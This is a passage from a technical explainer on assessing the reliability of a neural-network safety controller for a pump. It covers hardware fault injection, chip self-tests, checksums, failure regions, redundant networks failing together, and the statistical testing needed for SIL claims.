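Tonetto and colleagues injected nearly 42 million bit flips while ten image classifiers ran on a simulated 8×8 array, and 0.55% of the faulty runs ended in a changed decision. The rate ranged from 0.11% to 1.00% across networks, and larger networks had lower rates on average. The average rate was 2.98% when they flipped bits directly in the software's variables, a method that is easier but ignores masking by the hardware.

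Software-only injection can also underestimate the effect of faults, as Esposito and colleagues found for permanent faults in tests of three image classifiers on an NVIDIA graphics processor. Corrupting the weights in software changed the decision in no more than 10% of cases and never caused a crash. When they imitated stuck bits in the processor's registers and arithmetic units at the level of single instructions, the decision changed in up to 31% of cases and up to 47.5% of runs crashed. Unlike a corrupted weight, which is one wrong number, a stuck register can corrupt a different number each time the program uses it.

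Results for one network don't transfer safely to another, even within the same machine. *CREATE* (2026) injects errors into AI systems that pair a planner with a controller. The errors skewed the planner's normalisation step (a rescaling of values between layers) heavily, but the controller's only moderately. In these studies, a "changed decision" means any change of label, so a fault-injection campaign for the pump should use demand cases and count only the faults that turn "start" into "leave off".

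Comparing outputs also works only if the chip produces an output. In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) studied a network that selects particle collisions in real time for the Belle II physics experiment. They simulated 1,442,840 bit flips in its chip design and looked for stalls, timeouts and unreadable output. They injected flips far faster than real radiation would, so almost every run of the full design failed, and the results are useful mainly for comparing parts of the design. The mean time to failure was 110 microseconds when they watched mainly the final output, but 44 microseconds when they also watched the data passing between stages, which shows that parts of the design had stopped working long before the failure could be seen in the output. For flips in the preprocessing stage alone, the two figures differed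 by 78.7%.

A stalled controller is especially dangerous for the pump because its last command was almost certainly to leave the pump off, and that command may remain in effect. A watchdog timer detects the stall and raises an alarm when no new result arrives.

### Testing the array each time it loads weights

Engineers can also look for permanent faults before they corrupt a calculation. In *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) run a test between steps of the network's own computation. An array is usually much smaller than a layer's weight matrix, so the chip loads the weights in blocks, called tiles. The test runs after each tile is loaded and before the real inputs arrive, so it runs many times within a large layer.

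The array in the study handles sparse networks, in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights differ from zero. Each unit stores two weights and their positions within the group of four, and uses the positions to pick the matching inputs. Four tests run in four consecutive clock cycles:

| Test | Inputs to each group of four | Result or action | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | V, the sum of the column's weights | Weight and output registers |
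| 2 | −1, −1, −1, −1, with −1 added at the top of the column | −V − 1 | The same registers, with every output bit reversed |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Sum of each weight times its position | Stored positions |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The chip forces which input each unit picks | Activation registers |

Tests 1 and 2 together detect any stuck output bit. If V is 5, for example, the correct results are 5 and −6, which are 00000101 and 11111010 in 8-bit binary. Each output bit should be 0 in one test and 1 in the other, so a stuck bit makes one of the results wrong. The chip compares each result with a reference calculated in advance from the weights. A mismatch identifies the faulty column but not the faulty unit.

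Peltekis and colleagues designed an 8×8 array for 16-bit integers and simulated every possible single stuck-at fault in its gates. Using the weights of three image classifiers, the tests detected 94.2% of the faults with ResNet50, 94.3% with DenseNet121 and 94.1% with VGG16. Coverage accumulates over successive tiles because each tile exercises different circuits. With ResNet50, coverage was 88.7% after the first layer and levelled off after the seventh. The tests added 0.5% to 2% to the running time, and the extra circuitry took up 3% of the array's area.

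Most of the missed faults were in the multipliers, on paths that the constant weights never activate. Binary multiplication adds shifted copies of the input, one for each 1 in the weight. A weight of 5 is 101 in binary, so the multiplier computes 5x as 4x + x, and the circuit that would add 2x contributes nothing. If a gate in that circuit sticks at 0, the answer is still correct for every x, so no test input can reveal the fault while the weight is 5. The fault would start to matter if retraining changed the weight to 7.

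So the missed faults are often harmless for the weights in use, and Peltekis and colleagues argue that if the array passes the test, its results for the current tile are almost certainly correct. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often a missed fault corrupts a real calculation. The test inputs are only −1 and the numbers from 1 to 4, and real inputs produce other carry patterns in the multiplier. Because the weights are part of the test, engineers also have to recalculate its coverage after retraining. The pump's network is small and has few tiles, so coverage might not reach 94%.

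Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that diagnostics detect. The 94.2% figure would equal it only if all the simulated faults were equally likely and equally dangerous, and if real damage behaved like stuck bits. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, Google, 2025) calls this stuck-at model grossly inaccurate.

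### Checking the results themselves

A bit that flips just after the test has passed will get through, so chips also need checks on the data and the calculation.

Error-correcting memory protects stored weights. It usually stores a few check bits with each weight and recalculates them when it reads the weight back. The pattern of mismatches gives the position of a single flipped bit, which the memory then corrects. The memory can detect two flipped bits but not correct them. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) builds on this scheme and sets weights with two flipped bits to zero, which limited the damage in a small digit classifier at error rates far above those of real memory. For the pump, raising an alarm and handing over to trip logic would be better, since a zero could silently remove the network's response to a slow loss of flow.

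Range limits cut off activations larger than any seen in fault-free runs. They stop the huge values that exponent flips produce, but a reversed sign can pass unnoticed. Esposito and colleagues tested three versions of these limits on three networks. The limits reduced wrong decisions in two of the networks, but two versions increased them in the third network, ResNet18, when the faults were in the hardware. A real emergency may also produce activations larger than any in the fault-free runs, so engineers should check the limits against demand cases.

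A checksum can detect errors in a layer's matrix multiplication by calculating the sum of the outputs in two ways. Suppose a layer has inputs (3, 2) and weight rows (4, 1) and (5, 2). Its outputs are 3×4 + 2×5 = 22 and 3×1 + 2×2 = 7, which add up to 29. The sums of the weight rows are 5 and 7, and 3×5 + 2×7 is also 29. If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 54, the two totals no longer agree. If the row sums were calculated in advance, the check also detects a weight that has changed since then. It can't detect a wrong input, because both totals use the same inputs.

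With integers, the two checksum totals must match exactly. Floating-point rounding makes them differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that tolerance. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) set the tolerance for a 16-bit floating-point format to allow one false alarm in a million matrix products. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Khosla also cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which checksums missed the silent errors of 14 out of 15 faulty production machines. Better designs may catch more errors. *FT-Transformer* (2025) reports 92.5% coverage for a new form of checksum, against 48% for the traditional form, at an error rate of one bit in ten million.

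*ReaLM* (2025) raises the opposite objection, that strict checksums trigger recomputation for errors the network would have tolerated. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) argues that checksums may be too slow for a real-time system and that they mostly detect faults without correcting them. These objections matter less for the pump, which has time to repeat a calculation and has trip logic to fall back on.

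Duplicated execution runs the whole calculation twice and compares the results. Two runs on one chip can reveal a transient fault that affects only one run, but a stuck bit may produce the same wrong answer both times. Mitra and colleagues consider this a minor concern in complex processors, whose internal state differs from run to run. A simple controller that repeats one fixed calculation probably varies less between runs, in which case doing the second run on another chip is safer.

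| Method | What it detects | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Flips in stored weights | Faults in arithmetic and control logic | 7 check bits per 32-bit weight; 47.5% more area for the version by Raji and colleagues |
| Range limits | Values far outside the normal range | Reversed signs, small errors | 14.3% overhead in *FT-Transformer* |
| Checksums | Wrong matrix products | Wrong inputs, small floating-point errors | 64 multiplications on top of 4,096, for a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs |
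| Duplicated execution | Almost any error that affects one copy | Identical errors in both copies | Over 100% more area and energy for duplicated logic, according to Mitra and colleagues; 62.5% overhead in *FT-Transformer* |

A third copy would allow a majority vote, and the controller could then continue after a fault. Sotiropoulos and colleagues ruled this out for the Belle II network because three copies would not fit on its chip. The pump's network is so small that the space needed for a third copy would hardly matter.

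### Chips that are defective on delivery

All of this assumes that the chip worked when the plant installed it. Mitra and colleagues report that about 5,000 per million processors in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that the factory tests missed, at least ten times the industry's targets. Some of these defects cause errors from the start, others only after some use. About 1,000 per million processors cause silent data corruption, meaning that a program finishes normally with a wrong result. In one set of tests, the median defective processor gave a wrong output about once in 1,200 hours of checking.

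These figures are for large data-centre chips, and it is unclear how far they apply to the simpler ones in embedded controllers. If the pump's controller had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of such a defect, and a defective chip failed on every demand, the defect would add 0.001 to the PFDavg, which is a rough upper limit. That would use up the whole SIL 3 allowance but only a tenth of the SIL 2 one. The true contribution is probably far smaller, since most defective chips compute correctly most of the time. But a defect that depends on particular values could make the chip fail on the same kind of demand every time.

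Google found 49% of the defective machines on one server platform through system health data, such as repeated crashes on the same processor core, and only 12% through testing before deployment. A plant with one controller has no fleet to compare it with, so it depends more on self-tests. Mitra and colleagues favour scan tests, in which the chip loads stored patterns into its internal storage cells and checks the response. One published design increases area and power by about 1% each and reduces performance by about 3%. Scan patterns don't depend on the network's weights, so they can reach the multiplier paths that the tests by Peltekis and colleagues leave out. Strauch's design alternates self-tests with the normal program, so the controller never has to stop.

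Even thorough test patterns can miss a marginal defect, which causes errors only at certain combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed. A chip might pass every self-test in a cool control cabinet, then fail when an emergency heats the room. The plant can reduce this risk by also running the self-tests when the cabinet is at its hottest.

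## Why do a network's errors gather on certain inputs?

A network on a fault-free chip can still miss demands, and its misses usually cluster in failure regions, sets of inputs that produce dangerous outputs. Together these regions make up the set D from the first section, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) from model error is the integral of the operating profile over D. Each region therefore adds the probability that a demand falls in it, so a small region can account for most of the total and a large one for none of it.

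Nobody knows the exact outline of D, so engineers divide the input space into cells that don't overlap. Let wᵢ be the probability that a demand falls in cell i, and qᵢ the share of the demands in that cell that the network misses. Then

PFD from model error = Σ wᵢqᵢ

Suppose the pump's demands fall into four coarse cells:

| Kind of demand | Weight w | Share missed q | w × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loss of flow | 0.700 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
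| Rising temperature, steady flow | 0.290 | 0.0003 | 0.00009 |
| Slow loss of flow | 0.008 | 0.6 | 0.00480 |
| Loss of flow with a drifting sensor | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |

The total miss rate is 0.0050, or one missed demand in 200. Slow losses make up 0.8% of the demands but 96% of the misses. Halving the miss rate for the two most common kinds of demand would reduce the total by less than 2%.

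### Where failure regions come from

A network's errors tend to cluster because its score normally changes gradually with its inputs. Suppose the pump starts when the score exceeds 3, the network gives 2.2 for a real demand, and a change of 1°C never moves the score by more than 0.4. The score then stays at or below 3 for every temperature within 2°C of that reading, so the network also misses any other real demand in that range.

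A network can be wrong across a whole region of inputs if it had few training examples there. Training usually minimises the average error over all the examples, so a few rare cases have little effect. If 8 of 100,000 examples are slow losses of flow, getting all eight wrong raises the network's error rate by only 0.008 percentage points. Where there are no examples, the output depends on how a function fitted to other inputs extrapolates.

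Ambiguous readings cause errors that more training can't remove. A 5% drop in a flow reading may come from a leak or from dirt on the meter. If the other readings are the same in both cases, the network gives the same command in both, and that command is wrong in one of them because only a leak requires starting the pump. The designer can add a sensor that distinguishes the two cases, or have the network start the pump in both and accept some needless starts.

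Changed conditions can move many demands into an unfamiliar area at once. A plant that draws warmer river water after a hot summer may see every coolant temperature shift by several degrees, including the temperatures that precede an emergency. (Runtime monitors try to recognise such inputs, as a later section describes.)

Near a decision boundary, where the network switches from one output to another, a very small disturbance can cause an error. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimated how often disturbing a single colour photograph causes an error. When they changed each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, a normally trained classifier gave the wrong label for about 42% of the altered copies. After adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed inputs to the training data,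 the estimate for the same photograph was practically zero.

Many testing tools search for adversarial examples, which are disturbed inputs that change the network's output. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that most of these tools ignore the operating profile, so engineers may spend their testing budget on inputs that hardly ever occur. The paper proposes searching for the examples that the system is relatively likely to encounter. Engineers would learn almost nothing about the plant's risk from an adversarial example in a cell of the table above with a weight of 10⁻¹².

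### What an average hides

People usually measure a network by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. Suppose the plant tests the pump's network on ten years of logs with one reading a minute, and the network should start the pump on only ten of those readings, all from a single emergency. A network that never starts the pump would be right on 5,255,990 of the 5,256,000 readings, an accuracy of 99.9998%.

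Testing only on demands removes this problem but not the one in the table, where the network is 99.5% accurate on demands but misses 60% of slow losses. A test set of 1,000 demands would contain about eight slow losses, too few to estimate the 60% miss rate reliably. If slow losses are also the emergencies that operators are least likely to notice, the network's errors are concentrated where it is most needed.

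A network's mean score can hide a large drop on one kind of input. Dong and colleagues tested a small ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, and scored it by average precision, which penalises both missed signs and false detections. After adversarial training, the mean over the five signs fell to 0.80. One sign scored 0.98, but the score for the one-way sign fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

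Balanced data sets make accuracy even harder to interpret. Developers often collect similar numbers of examples of every kind of input so that the network learns the rare ones too. This is sensible for training, but accuracy on a balanced test set weights slow and fast losses equally, so it estimates Σ wᵢqᵢ with the wrong weights wᵢ.

### Errors that last

Errors also cluster in time. Readings taken a second apart are nearly the same, so if one is in a failure region, the next one probably is too.

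Repeating the decision therefore gives much less protection than it seems to. Suppose the network is wrong on 10% of the steps during demands, and the pump starts if the network commands it to on any of 60 successive steps. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing a demand would be 0.1⁶⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. If the errors instead all come from one kind of emergency, which makes up 10% of demands and whose inputs stay in a failure region for all 60 steps, the network misses one demand in ten.

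Persistence also weakens the evidence from a test without errors. Take a network that is wrong on 0.1% of steps in continuous use. With independent steps, 2,995 of them would have a 95% chance of revealing an error. Now suppose that errors come in runs with an average length of 50 steps. New runs start only about once in 50,000 steps, because

0.001 / 50 = 0.00002

and the chance of seeing no error in 2,995 successive steps is about e^(−0.06), or 94%. The engineers would need about 150,000 steps, fifty times as many, for the same 95% chance of finding an error. Recording the data ten times as often wouldn't help, because each run of errors would then contain ten times as many steps.

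The remedy is to define trials so that successive ones are nearly independent. For a camera that detects objects, Dong and colleagues count an image as an input only when an object first becomes visible in it, and treat later tracking of that object as a separate function. For the pump, the natural trial is one complete demand, however many readings it contains. Even then, two demands in the same week may share a cause, such as a partly blocked filter.

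### Estimating the sum cell by cell

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, turn the sum over cells into a method for estimating the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They demonstrate it on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two classes. The sides of the square have length 1, and each point could stand for a pair of sensor readings. The method has four steps:

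1. Divide the square into cells so small that each should have only one correct label. The closest points with different labels suggested a limit of 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's weight wᵢ. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every recorded point and adds the bumps up. The height of the sum at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, is its weight.
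3. Estimate each cell's error rate qᵢ. The program draws random points from the cell, runs the network on them and counts the wrong labels. This is a measure of local robustness, meaning how well the correct output survives small changes in the input.
4. Multiply each wᵢ by its qᵢ and add the products. The uncertainties in both factors give an upper confidence bound on the total.

Step 3 needs the correct label for every cell. If a cell contains recorded points, the method uses their label. If their labels conflict, it cautiously sets qᵢ to 1. If a cell has no recorded points, the method takes the network's majority answer in that cell as correct.

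| Data set | Test error | Plain average of qᵢ | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mobility points | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR10, colour photographs | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

For the Siemens Mobility points, weighting the cells raises the estimate from an unweighted average of 0.0030 to 0.0049, because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where the two classes meet and most inputs fall.

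The low estimates for the three sets of points are less convincing. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to the networks being robust on such simple data. But they also assume that the data come from the operating profile. In that case the test error estimates the same probability, and for the sparse set the test error is almost ten times as high as their estimate.

The rule for empty cells may explain part of the gap. If a failure region fills a cell that has no recorded points, the network's majority answer there is wrong, but the method treats it as correct and qᵢ is near zero. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is largest for the sparse set and smallest for the dense one. The pump's network always gives the same wrong command for slow losses of flow, so the method could count them as handled perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on a strong assumption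 in cells where a network does worse than chance, and suggest that people may have to label those cells.

The confidence bound doesn't cover this kind of error. For the Siemens Mobility points, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The gap is small because the calculation treats the errors in the cell estimates as independent, so they largely cancel out. But each bump in step 2 is about fifty cells wide, so neighbouring weights depend on the same recorded points and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify.

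### More inputs, far more cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the pump's network takes the last ten values of temperature and flow, it has 20 inputs, and dividing the range of each into even ten parts would give 10²⁰ cells.

For images, Zhao and colleagues trained a second network to compress each picture into 8 or 16 numbers, and divided this smaller space into cells instead. They then tested only the cells with the highest weights: 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. Testing the photographs took about 43 hours, at 6.74 seconds per cell.

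One suggestion is to test only the heaviest cells, up to 99% of the total weight, and assume that the network always fails in the rest. This is safe, but it adds 0.01 to the estimate however good the network is, so no network could reach SIL 2. Assuming an average error rate for the untested cells would avoid this problem, but those cells are likely to include rare emergencies.

Dong and colleagues extended the method by testing a random sample of small regions around recorded images, and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle as well as the ground robot. Each of the vehicle's images consists of 196,608 numbers, which they compressed to eight. The estimates reflected the benefit of adversarial training for the vehicle, but the results for the ground robot showed that too large a loss of accuracy can cancel this benefit.

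The digit results show more clearly how much the estimate depends on the method. For a classifier with the same training and test errors as the one in the table, Dong and colleagues report an estimate of 0.00047 instead of 0.037. Read as probabilities of failure on demand, 0.00047 would be in the SIL 3 band and 0.037 in the SIL 1 band. The two versions of the method define their regions differently, so neither result refutes the other, but an assessor couldn't base a SIL claim on either.

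The difficulties that Dong and colleagues list apply to almost any method of this kind. Engineers have to learn the operating profile from sparse data in a high-dimensional space, and they need correct labels for inputs that nobody has labelled. Real inputs may be spread unevenly within a cell, since lighting or sensor noise follows its own patterns. Errors inside a good cell are so rare that simple random sampling hardly ever finds one, and the tested regions are a tiny fraction of the total.

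### Why redundant networks fail together

If one network misses slow losses of flow, one remedy is to train a second network and let either start the pump. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same demands. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that separate teams write to one specification. Their argument also applies to networks from separate training runs.

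Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For networks, "randomly chosen" can mean trained from random starting weights. Averaged over the operating profile, one version fails with probability E[θ]. Two versions developed independently both fail on a given input x with probability θ(x)², because neither development influenced the other. Over all inputs, the joint probability is therefore

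P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input that can occur is equally difficult. So when some inputs are harder than others, independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

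Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each network misses a hard one with probability 0.5 and any other with probability 10⁻⁴. Then

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.0051

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0025

If the two networks failed independently, both would miss a demand with probability 0.0051², or 0.000026. The true joint probability is about 96 times as high, because when one network misses a demand, the other also misses it with probability 0.49. Adding the second network therefore halves the probability of failure instead of reducing it by a factor of about 200.

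When redundant networks fail on the same difficult input, reliability engineers would call it a common-cause failure, meaning that several redundant parts fail from one shared cause. Separate power supplies or chips don't protect against it, because the shared cause is the input.

Majority voting does even worse in this example. If three networks vote on each hard demand and each is wrong with probability 0.5, the majority is also wrong with probability 0.5. The three together miss about 0.0050 of all demands, hardly fewer than one network alone, and adding more voters doesn't help. If each network missed hard demands with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three would raise the probability of a miss to 0.65.

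Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case, in which no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail and the average probability of failure is 2 × 10⁻⁴. A majority vote among five versions reduced that probability by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting below 10⁻⁹ would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements, so they chose these failure probabilities for illustration.

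Ganssle describes an experiment on ordinary software in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version of the same program, then ran each version through a million tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Networks trained on the same data have another source of shared failures, since any gap in that data affects all of them.

However, the theorem is about averages over all possible pairs. Two particular networks may have failure regions that don't overlap, so the actual pair is worth testing. In 10,000 fresh demands from the example above, an engineer would expect 25 joint misses, compared with 0.26 if the networks failed independently. A test of that size would easily reveal the dependence if hard demands appeared in it as often as they do in service.

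### Making the versions different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in 1989 to versions that come from deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint probability becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails together less often than independence predicts.

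Suppose each method again has 1% of demands on which it fails with probability 0.5, but no demand is hard for both. The joint probability falls from 0.0025 to about 0.000001, some 26 times lower than if the methods failed independently. But if just a tenth of each method's hard demands are also hard for the other, the joint probability rises to 0.00025, nearly ten times the independent figure.

Training the pump's two networks from different random starting weights doesn't change the method, so Eckhardt and Lee's model still applies. In that model the same demands are difficult for both networks, so the covariance of their difficulty is just its variance. A network that reads pump vibration and pressure instead of temperature and flow is more likely to fail on different demands. So is plain trip logic, because it isn't trained on data and can't inherit gaps in it. Neither helps with an emergency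 that affects every sensor's readings too little to be detected.

Later testing can also make the networks less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. The same could happen with networks if engineers add every newly found miss to both training sets. Each network would improve on the demands that only it used to miss, so a growing share of the remaining misses would be common to both.

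## How much failure-free operation supports a failure-rate claim?

Engineers can put an upper limit on a network's probability of failure by counting the demands it has handled correctly, without locating any of its failure regions. This takes a great many demands, and the limit applies only to the operating profile the demands came from.

### Three divided by the target

The earlier calculation of how many fresh cases it takes to reveal a model error also gives the length of a clean record. If n independent demands have a 95% chance of revealing a miss probability of p, a network with that probability has only a 5% chance of getting through them without a miss. To claim that the true probability is below p, engineers therefore need the same number of demands:

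n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. A continuous controller with a constant failure rate λ runs for T hours without failing with probability e^(−λT), so it needs T = 3/λ. At the upper limit of each SIL band, this gives:

| SIL | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | Years for one controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| 2 | 299 | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 |
| 3 | 2,995 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,420 |
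| 4 | 29,956 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,200 |

The 95% confidence that such a record gives means that a network worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. People easily misread it as a 95% probability that this network is below the limit, but that probability also depends on what engineers knew before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

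A network has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing the test. The pump's network misses one demand in 200, which is within the SIL 2 band, yet it would get through 299 demands without a miss only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, it could miss at most about one demand in 1,340.

If the network misses one demand during the test, supporting the same claim takes about 4.74/p demands; with two misses, it takes about 6.30/p. These figures assume engineers fix the length of the test in advance. If they plan for 3/p demands, see a miss and then extend the test to 4.74/p, a network whose failure rate is exactly p has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

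Braband and Schäbe quote an earlier paper's figures of 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure agrees with the table, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times the table's. It corresponds to 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, whereas the SIL 4 figure corresponds to the lenient end of its band. Using the lenient end for both would give 3 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1, and using the strict end for both would give 3 × 10⁹ hours for SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe don't explain the choice, so the SIL 1 figure is best read as a stricter requirement than the band implies.

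Several copies of a controller can accumulate the hours together. A thousand copies would reach 3 × 10⁵ hours in under two weeks, but would still need 34 years to reach 3 × 10⁸. Braband and Schäbe allow pooling hours only if the copies are alike and run in similar environments. They report that companies still find it hard to collect enough hours, and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

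Failure-free operation also supports a failure-rate claim only if any failures would have been noticed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can intervene in a car's driving. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the log doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. In the pump example, a missed demand could pass for normal operation if the flow recovered by itself.

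### Targets that testing cannot reach

Showing that a system meets civil aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour would require 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* both made this argument for software in 1993. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) summarise the argument that nobody could convincingly show that complex software was free of faults, or do the testing needed to show that the remaining faults would cause catastrophes rarely enough.

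A short calculation shows how little a clean record promises by itself. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after t hours without a failure the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A controller that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running another year without failure, and a 95% chance of running another 19 days. Confidence that it will run without failure for much longer than it already has must come mostly from what engineers knew before the run began.

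According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities ask for evidence of good development practice and don't require a statistical demonstration for design faults. The British nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, but usually for systems with far less extreme failure-rate targets.

In the 2016 RAND Corporation study *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 traffic fatalities per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it matches this rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a fatality. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 fatalities and the fleet about 43, a difference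 barely large enough to rule out chance.

Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo's cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles on public roads, about 7% of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Fleets have driven much further since, but comparing a company's total with Kalra and Paddock's figures can mislead, because the miles come from many versions of the software and from roads and weather that may not match future use. Claims about more frequent events need less driving. For example, supporting a limit of one crash in ten million miles takes 30 million crash-free miles.

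### Starting from a limited prior belief

Bayesian inference can combine a test record with earlier knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate before the test. Few assessors could justify one in detail, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on those details. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only two statements from the assessor and assumes the worst about everything else. For the pump's network it could work like this:

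1. The assessor states a prior confidence θ that the network meets a target ε, and a lower bound that no such network could beat. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the network misses no more than one demand in 10,000, and certain that it misses at least one in a million.
2. The assessor chooses the limit b to be claimed. Here b is 10⁻³, the upper limit of the SIL 3 band.
3. Infinitely many prior distributions fit the two statements. Zhao and colleagues prove which of them leaves the least confidence in the claim. After a test without failures, it contains only two possible networks. One is exactly at ε and has probability θ, because it is the acceptable network least likely to pass. The other is just above b and has probability 1 − θ, because it is the unacceptable network most likely to pass.
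4. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that the true miss probability is no higher than b:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With 830 demands and no misses, the acceptable network contributes 0.9 × 0.9999⁸³⁰ = 0.828 and the unacceptable one 0.1 × 0.999⁸³⁰ = 0.044. The confidence that the network is acceptable is 0.828/(0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. The classical formula requires 2,995 demands for the same limit, more than three times as many.

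A weaker prior belief removes the advantage. With 50% prior confidence, the assessor needs 3,270 demands, and with 10%, 5,710. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. An assessor who is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles to claim that it is at least as safe as they are, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor with 10% confidence needs 476 million. No amount of testing can support a limit stricter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to think the network is any better than that.

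The method therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. One possible source is the share of similarly verified systems that later proved as good as expected. Some systems have fallen short despite expensive development and verification. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

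There is even less experience to draw on for a learned controller. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2020), Zhao, Robu and colleagues would base much of the prior confidence on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the pump, that subsystem would be the trip logic. They consider it an unsolved problem how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

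A failure during the test also sharply increases the number of demands CBI requires. If the pump's network misses one demand, the number rises from 830 to about 7,660. The worst case among acceptable networks is now one at the lower bound of one miss in a million, because such a network would almost never produce the observed miss. The lower bound had no effect before the miss, but setting it at one in a hundred million would now raise the number to about 12,250. For cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that a claim of being 20% safer than human drivers would take 79 billion miles after 43 fatalities, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

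Salako and Muhammad show that failing to record the type of each failure can make the result too favourable. A monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. As long as it does neither, the number of trials needed is the same whether or not the log distinguishes the two. If one failure occurs and the log records its type, but the assessor has stated a lower bound only for the two failure probabilities combined, the worst acceptable monitor is one that never has that type of failure. Observing the failure rules that monitor out, so confidence drops to zero and no finite number of further successes restores it. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number is enough. The assessor would therefore claim more confidence with the less detailed log. Stating a separate lower bound for each type of failure, if the evidence supports one, avoids this problem.

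### When the conditions vary

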